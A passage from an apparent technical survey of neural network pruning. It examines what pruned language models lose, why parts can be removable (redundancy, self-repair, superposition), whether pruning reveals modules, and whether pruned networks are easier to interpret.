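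These results also show why a small test can't establish that a pruned model is as good as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons, in an audit that focuses on quantisation. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to show that two accuracies differ by less than a margin m, when a share d of the answers flip:

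n = (2.49 × √d / m)²

The number 2.49 comes from allowing a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and requiring an 80% chance of recognising models that really are equally accurate. With 16% flips and a margin of 2 points, n is about 2,500 questions, so the 100 in the invented exam are far too few.

### What pruned language models lose

Studies disagree about which abilities pruning damages first. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* reports that question answering and text prediction deteriorate faster than scores on reasoning benchmarks. By contrast, *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning hurts performance more when models write out long reasoning than on typical language tasks.

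Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested both kinds of ability in a 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason in this way. They removed half its weights with SparseGPT and got these scores:

| Test | What it requires | Full model | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 65.6% | 23.3% |
| FOLIO | Logical deduction | 79.8% | 71.6% |
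| Temporal Sequences | Reasoning about times | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| MuSiQue | Combining remembered facts | 13.3% | 6.7% |

They conclude that the number of weights matters more for remembered knowledge than for reasoning. The table doesn't clearly support this for pruning, because the MuSiQue score halved while the AIME score fell by nearly two thirds. MuSiQue requires reasoning as well as memory, so its lower score could come from losing either.

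The length of the answer may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several reasoning models with SparseGPT and gave them at most 16,384 tokens per problem. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, they looked at the harder problems in the MATH-500 collection that the full model had solved:

| Weights removed | Right | Never finished | Finished but wrong |
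|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

Almost all the additional failures at 60% sparsity came from answers the model never finished. The model had already written the right answer in 41.4% of its unfinished attempts on MATH-500, typically about 13% of the way through the text. It then kept reconsidering or repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Quadrupling the token limit barely improved accuracy on another test.

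Nguyen and colleagues then gave the pruned model the full model's reasoning up to the point where the full model had stopped. At 60% sparsity, the pruned model gave the stop marker a probability of 92%, so it could still identify a good place to stop. At 70% sparsity, the probability was 4%. They also improved accuracy in six pruned models, without changing any weights, by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream to steer them towards finishing. The pruned models therefore still had some of the ability they seemed to have lost. The removed weights had helped the model finish its reasoning, which a test with one-word answers would not show.

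A pruned model can still reach correct answers but use longer reasoning to do so. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports a pruned model that lost only 1.9 points on the school maths problems of GSM8K, while the average length of its reasoning rose from 386 to 799 tokens. The same model lost 14 points on AIME.

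Weights that are unnecessary for one test may support something the test doesn't measure. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads that looked redundant on a chosen benchmark. The models kept or improved their benchmark scores but reproduced far fewer of the passages they had memorised word for word. Removing random heads sometimes reduced recall even more, so this result doesn't show that the heads that looked redundant specialised in memorised text. Exact recall may be easy to disrupt, since one wrong token can break a passage. A better test of whether pruning affects rare knowledge more would compare how often a pruned model forgets rare and common facts of the same kind.

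### Four reasons a part can be removable

When a network still works without some part, there are at least four possible reasons:

- **It does nothing.** The part never affects the output, like the weights that pruning has cut off from every working path.
- **Another part duplicates it.** The same information is already available elsewhere in the network.
- **Another part takes over.** A second part changes its activity when the first one is gone. This is called self-repair.
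- **Its contribution is small.** The part affects many outputs slightly, but rarely by enough to change an answer.

The part is useless to the original network only in the first case. The reasons can also overlap, and a pruning curve doesn't distinguish between them.

### Idle and duplicate units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "prunable" units, which a network can lose without much change to its output, from "redundant" units, whose activity is a weighted sum of other units' activity. A unit can be either one without being the other.

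Suppose two units always have the same activation, u, and the network should output u. If their outgoing weights are 1 and 0, the second unit is both redundant and prunable. If the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, the output is still 5.5u − 4.5u = u, but deleting the second unit changes it to 5.5u and deleting the first changes it to −4.5u. The units are still duplicates, but neither can be pruned without also changing the other's outgoing weight. Conversely, a unit with unique activity can be pruned if it doesn't affect later layers.

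Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at a quarter to four times the standard width. They estimated the number of prunable units by deleting random ones until 20% of the network's answers changed. To estimate redundancy, they counted how many independent patterns of activity accounted for 95% of the variation in each layer. In nearly all their experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both.

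Extra width produced mainly prunable units in some networks and mainly redundant ones in others, even though the networks differed only in the size of their random starting weights. A pruning test could therefore give very different results for two equally wide networks even if both had plenty of spare units. It also can't distinguish prunable units that are inactive from those that are active but whose output later layers don't use.

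Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found duplication spread across a whole layer. They kept a random fifth of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on those units to classify CIFAR-10 images came within 5% of the accuracy of one trained on all 2,048. Different random selections worked about equally well, so the information wasn't confined to a few important units.

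The amount of duplication Nanda and colleagues found depended on the task. Keeping 90% of the full layer's performance required a tenth of the units for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but four fifths for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. They also warn that using fewer units can widen the accuracy gaps between classes.

Their experiment shows that many units carry overlapping information, but not that the original network could work without them. They trained a new classifier for each selection of units, so the classifier could adjust to the missing ones, whereas the network's own output layer had learned to use all 2,048.

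### Parts that take over when others are gone

Duplicate units are already active before pruning. In self-repair, a remaining part changes what it does in response to the removal, so measuring only the final output can make the removed part look less important than it was.

Suppose three parts of a language model affect the score of the correct next word. An attention head adds 3, a later head adds 1, and a still later layer subtracts 1 because it lowers the score of whichever word is leading. The total is 3. When a researcher switches off the first head, the later head adds 2 instead of 1, and the last layer subtracts only 0.2. The total is now 1.8, so the score has fallen by 1.2, although the first head had been adding 3.

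McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of change in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how a language model recalls facts. When they switched off one attention layer, a later attention layer made up for part of the loss. Late MLP layers, which normally suppress the most likely word, also suppressed it less. Both changes occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might teach a network to keep backups.

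In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) switched off single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text rather than a narrow task. Later parts of the model often compensated for the missing head, but the amount varied greatly between passages. The repair was generally incomplete, though it sometimes more than replaced what the head had contributed.

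One cause of this repair is rescaling. Before a model predicts the next word, it divides the residual stream by roughly its size. If the stream has size 10 and the parts favouring the right word add 6 in total, the scaled score is 0.60. Suppose a head that contributed 2 of those 6 is switched off and the stream shrinks to size 9. The score is then 4/9, or 0.44, instead of the 0.40 it would be if the size had stayed at 10. The rescaling has repaired about a fifth of the loss without any other part acting as a backup. Rushing and Nanda also traced some repair to small sets of neurons that normally suppress the head's contribution and do so less when the head is absent.

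Self-repair could help explain why many attention heads look unnecessary when researchers remove them one at a time but not when they remove many together. It is less likely to explain why a language model still works after losing half its weights, because pruning also damages the parts that would have to compensate. The two self-repair studies switched off whole heads or layers, so they don't show how well a model compensates for losing individual weights.

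### Small contributions and superposition

Many weights may be removable because each has only a small effect. Suppose pruning removes 1,000 contributions to an answer's score, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most cancel, and their total is typically about √1000 × 0.01, or 0.3. A change that size may flip an answer that leads by 0.1, but not one that leads by 2. This fits Felicio's finding that pruning acts much like random noise, though that doesn't prove the removed weights worked this way.

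One source of small, overlapping contributions is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to use superposition when each feature is rarely present.

Three features can share two units if each has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

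feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the weights from a feature to the two units. When several features are present, each unit adds up the numbers it gets from them. The next layer has one output per feature, which multiplies the values of the two units by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products and sets negative sums to zero.

If only feature 1 is present, the units have the values 1 and 0. The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The network still detects both features, but each halves the other's output. This does little harm if they seldom occur together.

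Through both units, each feature has a combined connection of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the other outputs. The −0.5 connections are interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Anthropic, 2025) uses this term for connections that result from features sharing units rather than from a useful relationship between them.

Interference weights are not the same as the weights that pruning removes. The example has ten nonzero weights, five leading into the two units and five leading out. Magnitude pruning would first remove the four weights of −0.5, with the following effect on the outputs:

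| Features present | Outputs before pruning | Outputs after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0.75 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The pruned network still detects every feature that appears alone, and it handles two of the three pairs better than before. But when features 2 and 3 appear together, it misses both. A test set in which that pair rarely appears would make the four removed weights look useless or even harmful.

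The four weights caused interference with feature 1, but they also reduced the interference between features 2 and 3, which grows from −0.5 to −0.75 without them. Successful pruning therefore doesn't show that the removed weights carried only interference, because a single weight can carry both interference and useful signals.

One could instead write the network as nine direct connections between features and delete the six interference weights. Every output would then be exactly right for every combination of features. But the result would no longer be the original network, because two units can't carry three independent signals. It would show the function the network approximates and leave out the mistakes the network makes when features occur together.

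In a real language model, researchers would also have to find the features first, and an unexpected connection between two features could be interference or a real relationship that nobody understands yet. Even if deleting the connection didn't hurt the model's performance on ordinary text, the connection could still be useful for rare inputs.

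## Does pruning show that a network is made of modules?

The fact that a network still works after losing most of its connections does not show that the rest form modules, each with its own job. Such modules require both structural and functional modularity. Structural modularity means that the weights divide the units into groups that are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other. Functional modularity means that different parts of the network carry out different functions. Because pruning deletes connections, it can increase structural modularity without changing which functions each part carries out.

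### Measuring how separate the groups are

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure structural modularity with the normalized cut. They ignore the signs of the weights, so a connection of −0.5 counts the same as one of 0.5. For each group of units, they divide the weight of the connections that leave the group by the total weight at the group's units, then add up the results:

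normalized cut = Σ (weight leaving group i) / (total weight at the units in group i)

A connection inside a group counts twice in the total, once for the unit at each end. A lower cut means the groups are more separate.

Suppose units a and b are in one layer and units c and d are in the next. The connections a–c and b–d have a weight of 1, and a–d and b–c have a weight of 0.2. Units a and c form one group, and b and d form the other. Each unit has a total weight of 1.2, so each group has 2.4. The connections leaving each group add up to 0.4, which is 1/6 of that group's total weight, so the normalized cut is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. If magnitude pruning removes the two weak connections, the normalized cut falls to 0.

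The pruned network looks perfectly modular, but this could easily happen by chance. There are six ways to place two connections in the four possible positions. In two of them, the connections share no unit, so the cut is 0. A random arrangement would therefore look perfectly modular a third of the time.

Filan and colleagues control for this by comparing each network with shuffled copies of itself. In a fully connected network, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, they shuffle the weights within each layer, then look for the best groups again and recalculate the cut. The copies have the same sparsity and weight sizes, so a lower cut in the original must come from how its weights are arranged. They usually make 50 copies. If the arrangement didn't matter, a network would have a lower cut than all 50 only about once in 51 tries.

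Finding the best possible groups takes too long in a large network, so they used an approximate method called spectral clustering and set it to find 12 groups. Dividing the cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's weight that leads out of the group. If all connections were equally strong and the groups were equal in size, that share would be about 11/12, and the cut would be about 11.

### How much of the change comes from sparsity alone?

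Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify handwritten digits. After 20 passes through the training data, they pruned the networks gradually to 90% sparsity over another 20 passes. They trained some of the networks with dropout. The table gives averages over five networks:

| Training | Weights removed | Normalized cut | Cut of shuffled copies |
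|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| With dropout | none | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| With dropout | 90% | 8.35 | 9.25 |

Every network had a lower cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies, even before pruning. Pruning lowered the cut of the ordinary networks by 1.14, but also lowered the cut of their shuffled copies by 0.98. Most of the apparent gain in modularity therefore came from having fewer connections.

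The rest of the gain is small but real. The gap between the networks and their copies grew from 0.14 to 0.30 in ordinary training, and from 0.33 to 0.90 with dropout. Some of this growth may come from the 20 extra passes of training, since the pruned networks weren't compared with unpruned ones trained for as long. The effect of dropout is surprising, because switching off some units during training should make each unit rely on many others.

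Even the most modular of these networks are far from having separate parts. A cut of 8.35 means that, on average, about 70% of the connection weight at a group's units links them to units outside the group. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues looked for two groups instead of 12, none of the pruned networks was significantly more modular than its shuffled copies.

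Pruning can lower a network's cut even when the network has learned nothing. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Pruning lowered their average cut from 10.29 to 9.34, but the shuffled copies averaged 9.33. None of the ten networks had a lower cut than all of its copies.

They then used only 3,000 noise images and trained for longer, so that networks without dropout could memorise every label. After pruning, these networks had an average cut of 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and all ten had a lower cut than every copy. Learning therefore arranges the weights into groups. But memorising random labels produced about as much grouping as learning to recognise digits, and random labels don't divide into meaningful subtasks. So a lower cut than the shuffled copies doesn't show that the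 groups correspond to meaningful subtasks.

The gap between a pruned network's cut and that of its shuffled copies can still depend on the task. Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into each image. In one version, the two digits always matched and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task splits naturally into parts, because the network can identify each digit separately before adding them. After pruning, the networks' cut was 0.11 below that of their shuffled copies on the first task and 0.72 below on the second. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the gaps were 0.35 and 0.41, so the task made much less difference. The cut also can't show whether any group handled one half of the image.

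A sparse network can even be less modular than expected by chance. Filan and colleagues trained some digit classifiers with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the training error and so pushes many weights towards zero. After pruning, these networks had a cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies.

### Convolutional networks and larger models

In small convolutional networks, pruning produced no more structure than the shuffled copies had. Filan and colleagues pruned 40 of these networks, trained on digits or clothing with four training methods, and none had a lower cut than every one of its shuffled copies. A lower cut means a more modular network. On digits with ordinary training, pruning lowered the average cut from 10.69 to 10.46, but the cut of the shuffled copies fell further, from 10.67 to 10.03, so the pruned networks were less modular than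 random arrangements of the same weights.

Pruning sometimes removed modular structure. Unpruned convolutional networks trained on digits with an L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights to the training error, had a cut of 8.05, compared with 10.25 for their shuffled copies. After pruning, the cut was 10.75 for the networks and 9.76 for the copies.

Filan and colleagues got mixed results with larger convolutional networks, versions of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Before pruning, the networks trained with dropout were less modular than their copies (8.84 against 8.28), but after pruning they were much more modular (6.34 against 7.98). The networks trained with neither dropout nor a penalty on the weights were far less modular than their copies both before and after pruning. The effect of pruning on modularity therefore depends on the kind of network and how it was trained.

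Filan and colleagues also measured six ready-made ImageNet classifiers without pruning them. Each had a lower cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, so a network doesn't need pruning to have this kind of structure. But the differences could be tiny. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185. On average, 34.4% of the weight at a group's units led out of the group, compared with 34.9% in the copies. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, because the copies varied so little, but it is too small to count as a division into modules.

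### Separate groups without separate jobs

Even finding no connections between two groups of neurons wouldn't show that the groups do different things. For example, a digit classifier could have two unconnected halves that each see the whole image and recognise all ten digits, with the network averaging their answers. Switching off one half might make the network less accurate, but it wouldn't remove any particular ability.

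The cut can also change when the network's function doesn't. A unit that turns negative sums into zero might have an incoming weight of 1 from its own group and an outgoing weight of 1 to another group, so half of its weight crosses between groups. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 makes the unit's activation ten times as large but doesn't change the signal it sends to the other group. Only 0.1 of its total weight of 10.1, or about 1%, now crosses between groups. Measured by its weights, the unit is now much more closely tied to its own group, although it still sends all its output to the other one.

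Filan and colleagues created structural groups just by changing a network's starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags. They then multiplied the starting weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and those between units with different tags by 0.6, and trained the network as usual. After pruning, the digit classifiers had an average cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights, and were just as accurate.

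The tags had nothing to do with digits, so most of this structure came from the starting weights rather than from the task. The groups may have developed different functions during training, but the cut can't show whether they did. The same technique had much less effect in convolutional networks.

Training a network to have a low cut can reduce its accuracy. Filan and colleagues penalized connections between groups in small digit classifiers. Combined with pruning, this lowered the cut from 7.11 to 5.51 but also lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network to form clusters reduced accuracy and didn't give the modules meaningful roles.

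That paper proposes a different approach, in which groups of neurons compete for inputs. One part of the training objective concentrates each input on a few groups, and another encourages different inputs to use different groups. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and the groups' activity became correlated with the inputs' classes. Specialised groups also appeared in dense training when the objective included the same two parts. This suggests that groups specialise when training rewards them for handling different inputs, and that separating their connections isn't enough.

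A network's structure can match its function when the task is simple and training encourages modules. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) developed a training method that encourages them. In networks that had learned mathematical formulas, the modules reflected how the formulas were built from simpler parts. They suggest that nothing in ordinary training favors such layouts, because swapping the positions of neurons within a layer changes neither the error nor the usual penalties on the weights.

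### Damaging one group at a time

A more direct test of function is to damage a group and see what the network can no longer do. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers. They divided each network into groups by spectral clustering, then split the groups by layer so that each test damaged units in only one layer. They set all the weights into and out of those units to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they repeated the test on 19 random sets of equally many units from that layer.

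Removing any large set of units hurts a network, so the damage from removing a cluster would be hard to interpret without comparing it to that from removing random sets. If clusters were no different from random sets, removing a cluster would do more damage than removing any of the 19 random sets only one time in 20.

Hod and colleagues found more highly damaging clusters than chance would produce. But the average cluster was often no more important than a random set. They scored each cluster from 0 to 2, where 1 means that losing it does as much damage as losing an average random set. These are the average scores when they clustered the whole network by its weights:

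| Network | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional | Digits | 0.84 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 1.21 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.93 |

The average can be below 1 even when unusually many clusters are important. Suppose that 3 of 10 clusters do more damage than all their random sets, while the other 7 do almost none. By chance, we would expect only about 0.5 of the 10 clusters to do more damage than all their random sets, so 3 is unusually many, even though most of the clusters are unimportant.

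If a cluster is responsible for recognising dogs, removing it should reduce accuracy on dogs much more than on cars. Hod and colleagues compared the loss of accuracy across classes and found almost no sign of this. Removing a cluster often reduced accuracy more evenly across the classes than removing a random set did.

Hod and colleagues did find another sign of specialisation. For each cluster, they generated an image that excited its units as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, a single image could excite the units of a cluster more strongly than those of a random set, so the units in a cluster probably respond to related visual patterns. The method doesn't identify the patterns or show what the network uses them for. They recommend it for finding groups that deserve closer study.

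*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by the same group (Casper, Hod and colleagues), concludes that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialised. The results above support a weaker claim, that some clusters are important and respond to related patterns. They also don't show that pruning creates specialised groups, because Hod and colleagues compared clusters with random sets, not pruned networks with unpruned ones.

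*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* damaged groups in a pruned network, a clothing classifier trained with dropout. Some groups were clearly important, but many were very small or made little difference to accuracy. The paper also damaged groups in pairs to see which depended on each other. If an early group stops mattering once a later group is damaged, the early group probably sends its useful information through the later one. Parts of the same cluster in different layers seemed to pass information to each other this way. But this was one small network, and the paper presents the analysis as exploratory.

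### Finding the weights for each subtask

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) start from a function and look for the weights it needs, rather than starting from the connections and then looking for a function, as in clustering. They train a network on a whole task, freeze its weights and choose one subtask. They then train a mask to keep the network accurate on that subtask, with a penalty for every weight the mask keeps.

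They looked for two properties that a modular network should have. It should use different weights for different functions, and it should reuse the same weights when it has to perform the same function in two places.

To test whether networks use different weights for different operations, researchers trained them to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified the operation. For each operation, a mask then picked out the weights the network needed. The two masks shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle, which suggests some specialisation. With only the weights for addition, an ordinary feedforward network tended to add even when told to multiply. An LSTM, which processes its input in repeated steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations seemed harder to separate.

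Overlap between two masks can be misleading when their sizes differ. The mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition, so even if it included every weight in the addition mask, the shared weights would be only 26% of the weights that appear in at least one mask. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they remove the weights.

To test for reuse, they trained networks to calculate two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time. These are its accuracies with different parts of the network in place:

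| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, with mostly separate weights for each sum. The LSTM did too, although it could have used the same weights to calculate one sum after the other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the weights must both carry numbers to the right place and do the calculation.

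Pruning can't remove either copy without losing a sum, because each copy is connected to different inputs and can't replace the other. A pruning test would therefore count the weights of both as necessary, although a differently organised network could use one set of weights for both sums.

Since training a mask can create a new function, the last row of the table is better evidence of a module than the mask's own accuracy. Csordás and colleagues trained the mask only on a + b, then removed the weights it had selected. They didn't adjust the remaining weights or choose them for their accuracy on c + d, so the network must have learned to calculate c + d with those weights during its original training.

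They also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class. Removing these weights significantly reduced accuracy on that class. Hod and colleagues found almost no class-specific clusters, but the two results don't conflict, because weights that serve one class can be spread over many units that also serve other classes. Clustering whole units would then miss them. A network can therefore have some functional specialisation that doesn't match its structural groups.

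### Many subnetworks for the same task

A module should also be identifiable. If several searches find different subnetworks for the same task, none of them can be called the module for that task.

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They searched for subnetworks by choosing which attention heads and MLP layers to keep, without changing any weights. They avoided pruning individual weights because this can produce subnetworks that behave quite differently from the original model. Every search kept all the MLP layers and removed only attention heads.

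They repeated the search 12 times with different random seeds, removing about half of the heads each time. On ordinary test sentences, all 12 subnetworks were within 3 percentage points of the full model. But they differed greatly on pairs designed to mislead a model that only looks for shared words. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor", though the words are the same. Likewise, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't imply "The actor ran". Two of the subnetworks scored as follows:

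| Subnetwork | Swapped subject and object | Sentences with "if" |
|---|---|---|
| No. 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| No. 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that appeared in all 12 of these subnetworks and in another 12 that kept only about 30% of the heads. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number of heads common to all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or less than 0.0001. This overlap is evidence against one possible explanation, that the model contains separate subnetworks that compete during training, with one relying on shared words and another on grammar. In that case, subnetworks that behave differently should have few heads in common.

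Four of the nine shared heads mainly linked words that appeared in both sentences. The sparser subnetworks still scored 74% to 76% on ordinary sentences but failed nearly all the misleading ones. The nine heads seem to support a shortcut based on shared words, so Bhaskar and colleagues call them the "heuristic core".

The shortcut doesn't seem to be a separate module. If it were, removing it should have left the rest of the model free to use grammar, but ablating heads in the core made the full model much worse at the misleading sentences. Other heads seem to use the core's simple features to compute something more complicated. As the model learned to handle misleading sentences, the smallest subnetwork that could match it on them grew. No subnetwork with more than 30% of the model's parts removed handled these sentences as well as the full model.

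These subnetworks are better described as overlapping selections from one system than as modules. All 12 subnetworks pass on ordinary test sentences, so those sentences can't show which one preserves the model's way of solving the task.

### Neurons that matter for one task

Language models can have parts that matter much more for one kind of task than for others. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, tested this in Qwen2.5 models that specialise in mathematics or computer code. For each MLP neuron, they compared its average activity on the model's specialist task with its activity on question answering and everyday dialogue. They divided the difference by how much the neuron's activity varied:

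selectivity = (average on specialist task − average on other tasks) / standard deviation

The 7-billion-weight mathematics model solved 94.47% of the school maths problems in GSM8K before any neurons were removed. Removing the least selective 10% of neurons in every layer, without retraining, lowered this to 92.19%. Removing the most selective 10% instead reduced it to almost zero, and the model often produced repetitive or meaningless text.

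When Siam and colleagues removed the neurons most selective for maths, the model's answers in question answering and dialogue stayed fairly close to the originals. Those answers changed more when they removed the least selective neurons. This is evidence against the selective neurons being important for everything, which the previous result alone left open. Each set of neurons therefore mattered more for one kind of task, as functional specialisation predicts.

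However, the comparison may understate the damage to the other tasks. A maths answer has to be exactly right, while Siam and colleagues scored the other answers by how similar in meaning they were to the original model's answers. An answer can stay similar in meaning and still get a name or date wrong. "Maths neurons" may also be too narrow a name. Siam and colleagues left code out of the comparison for the maths models because earlier work suggests that mathematics and code share some skills, so some of the selective neurons may be just as important for programming.

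Siam and colleagues also chose neurons by their activity, taking the same share from every layer. They didn't test whether the selective neurons connect mainly to each other, so the neurons that matter for maths could be scattered through the network, each strongly connected to neurons that do something else.

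## Are pruned networks easier to interpret?

Most tests on image classifiers don't support the idea that pruned networks are easier to understand, even though a network with a tenth of its connections left has far fewer to trace. Moderate pruning usually changes measures of interpretability little or inconsistently, and some apparent improvements have other causes, such as retraining.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, set out three hypotheses:

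- **No effect.** Interpretability stays the same until pruning also reduces accuracy.
- **Improvement.** Unnecessary weights obscure the simpler function that the network has learned, and removing them reveals it.
- **Harm.** A large network has room to represent many concepts separately, while a smaller one has to compress them into forms that are harder to recognise.

### Counting units that match a concept

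Frankle and Bau tested these hypotheses with network dissection, a method from *Network Dissection* (2017). It looks for units that respond to something people have a name for, using images in which every pixel has labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method has four steps:

1. Record where in each image the unit is active.
2. Mark the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% of all its activations.
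3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either.
4. Count the unit as interpretable if this overlap is above 0.05 for some concept.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both sets. The overlap is 400 divided by the 3,600 pixels in at least one set, or 0.11, so the unit counts as a dog detector. But 191 shared pixels would also be enough, even though 809 of the 1,000 pixels the unit marks would then lie outside any dog.

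Frankle and Bau applied this to ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. (Their text says they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but the methods they cite remove the lowest, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

After eight rounds of pruning, 16.8% of the weights remained and accuracy still matched the original. The number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they matched also held steady up to that point, then declined along with accuracy. All three networks, trained from different starting values, followed this pattern, which supports the first hypothesis. The abstract says interpretability lasts until "more than 90%" of the weights are gone, but only 83.2% were gone after eight rounds, and accuracy was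 already a percentage point lower with 10% remaining.

The total number of interpretable units can stay steady while individual units change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the original group kept their concept. Some of this change may not come from pruning, because retraining an unpruned network from the same early point might also change what its units respond to. Frankle and Bau don't make that comparison. They note that pruned networks might behave differently if they kept their trained weights instead of being retrained almost from the beginning.

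Counting units makes sense only if individual units are meaningful coordinates for the network's activity. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this by randomly rotating a layer's activations. The number of concepts that matched a unit fell significantly in both networks tested, so their original units lined up with concepts better than random directions did.

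Even so, the count covers only a small part of a network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in the network that scored best, a ResNet, few units overlap any concept by more than 4%. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Pruning could make all the unmatched units clearer or more confusing without changing the count. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise that concept.

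### High scores without understanding

*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) used a different score, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. The score estimates how easily someone could predict a unit's response to a new image. It is based on how much more the images that strongly activate the unit look like each other than like images that activate it weakly.

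The score had almost no relationship with the share of weights removed (a correlation of 0.092), which again favours the first hypothesis. But the score has a serious weakness, because some networks that hadn't been retrained after pruning scored highly even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network could have units that respond predictably to colours and still be useless at recognising objects.

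They also trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more passes through the data, to check whether the extra training explained the accuracy of their pruned networks. It reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for a retrained network with 60% of its weights removed. They report only accuracy for this control, so their interpretability results don't separate the effect of pruning from that of retraining.

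In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found that pruning increased the number of interpretable units in a ResNet-18. They pruned the network in several rounds, using the lottery ticket procedure. After each round they reset the surviving weights to their random starting values and, before any retraining, counted the units that matched a concept. The count rose as pruning continued, mostly because some units began to match simple concepts such as colours. Khan and colleagues suggest that the mask had captured something from training, which fits the earlier finding that a mask can make a random network perform a task. But the higher count can't show that pruning revealed how the trained network worked, because the trained weights had been reset before the units were counted.

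### Heat maps and concepts

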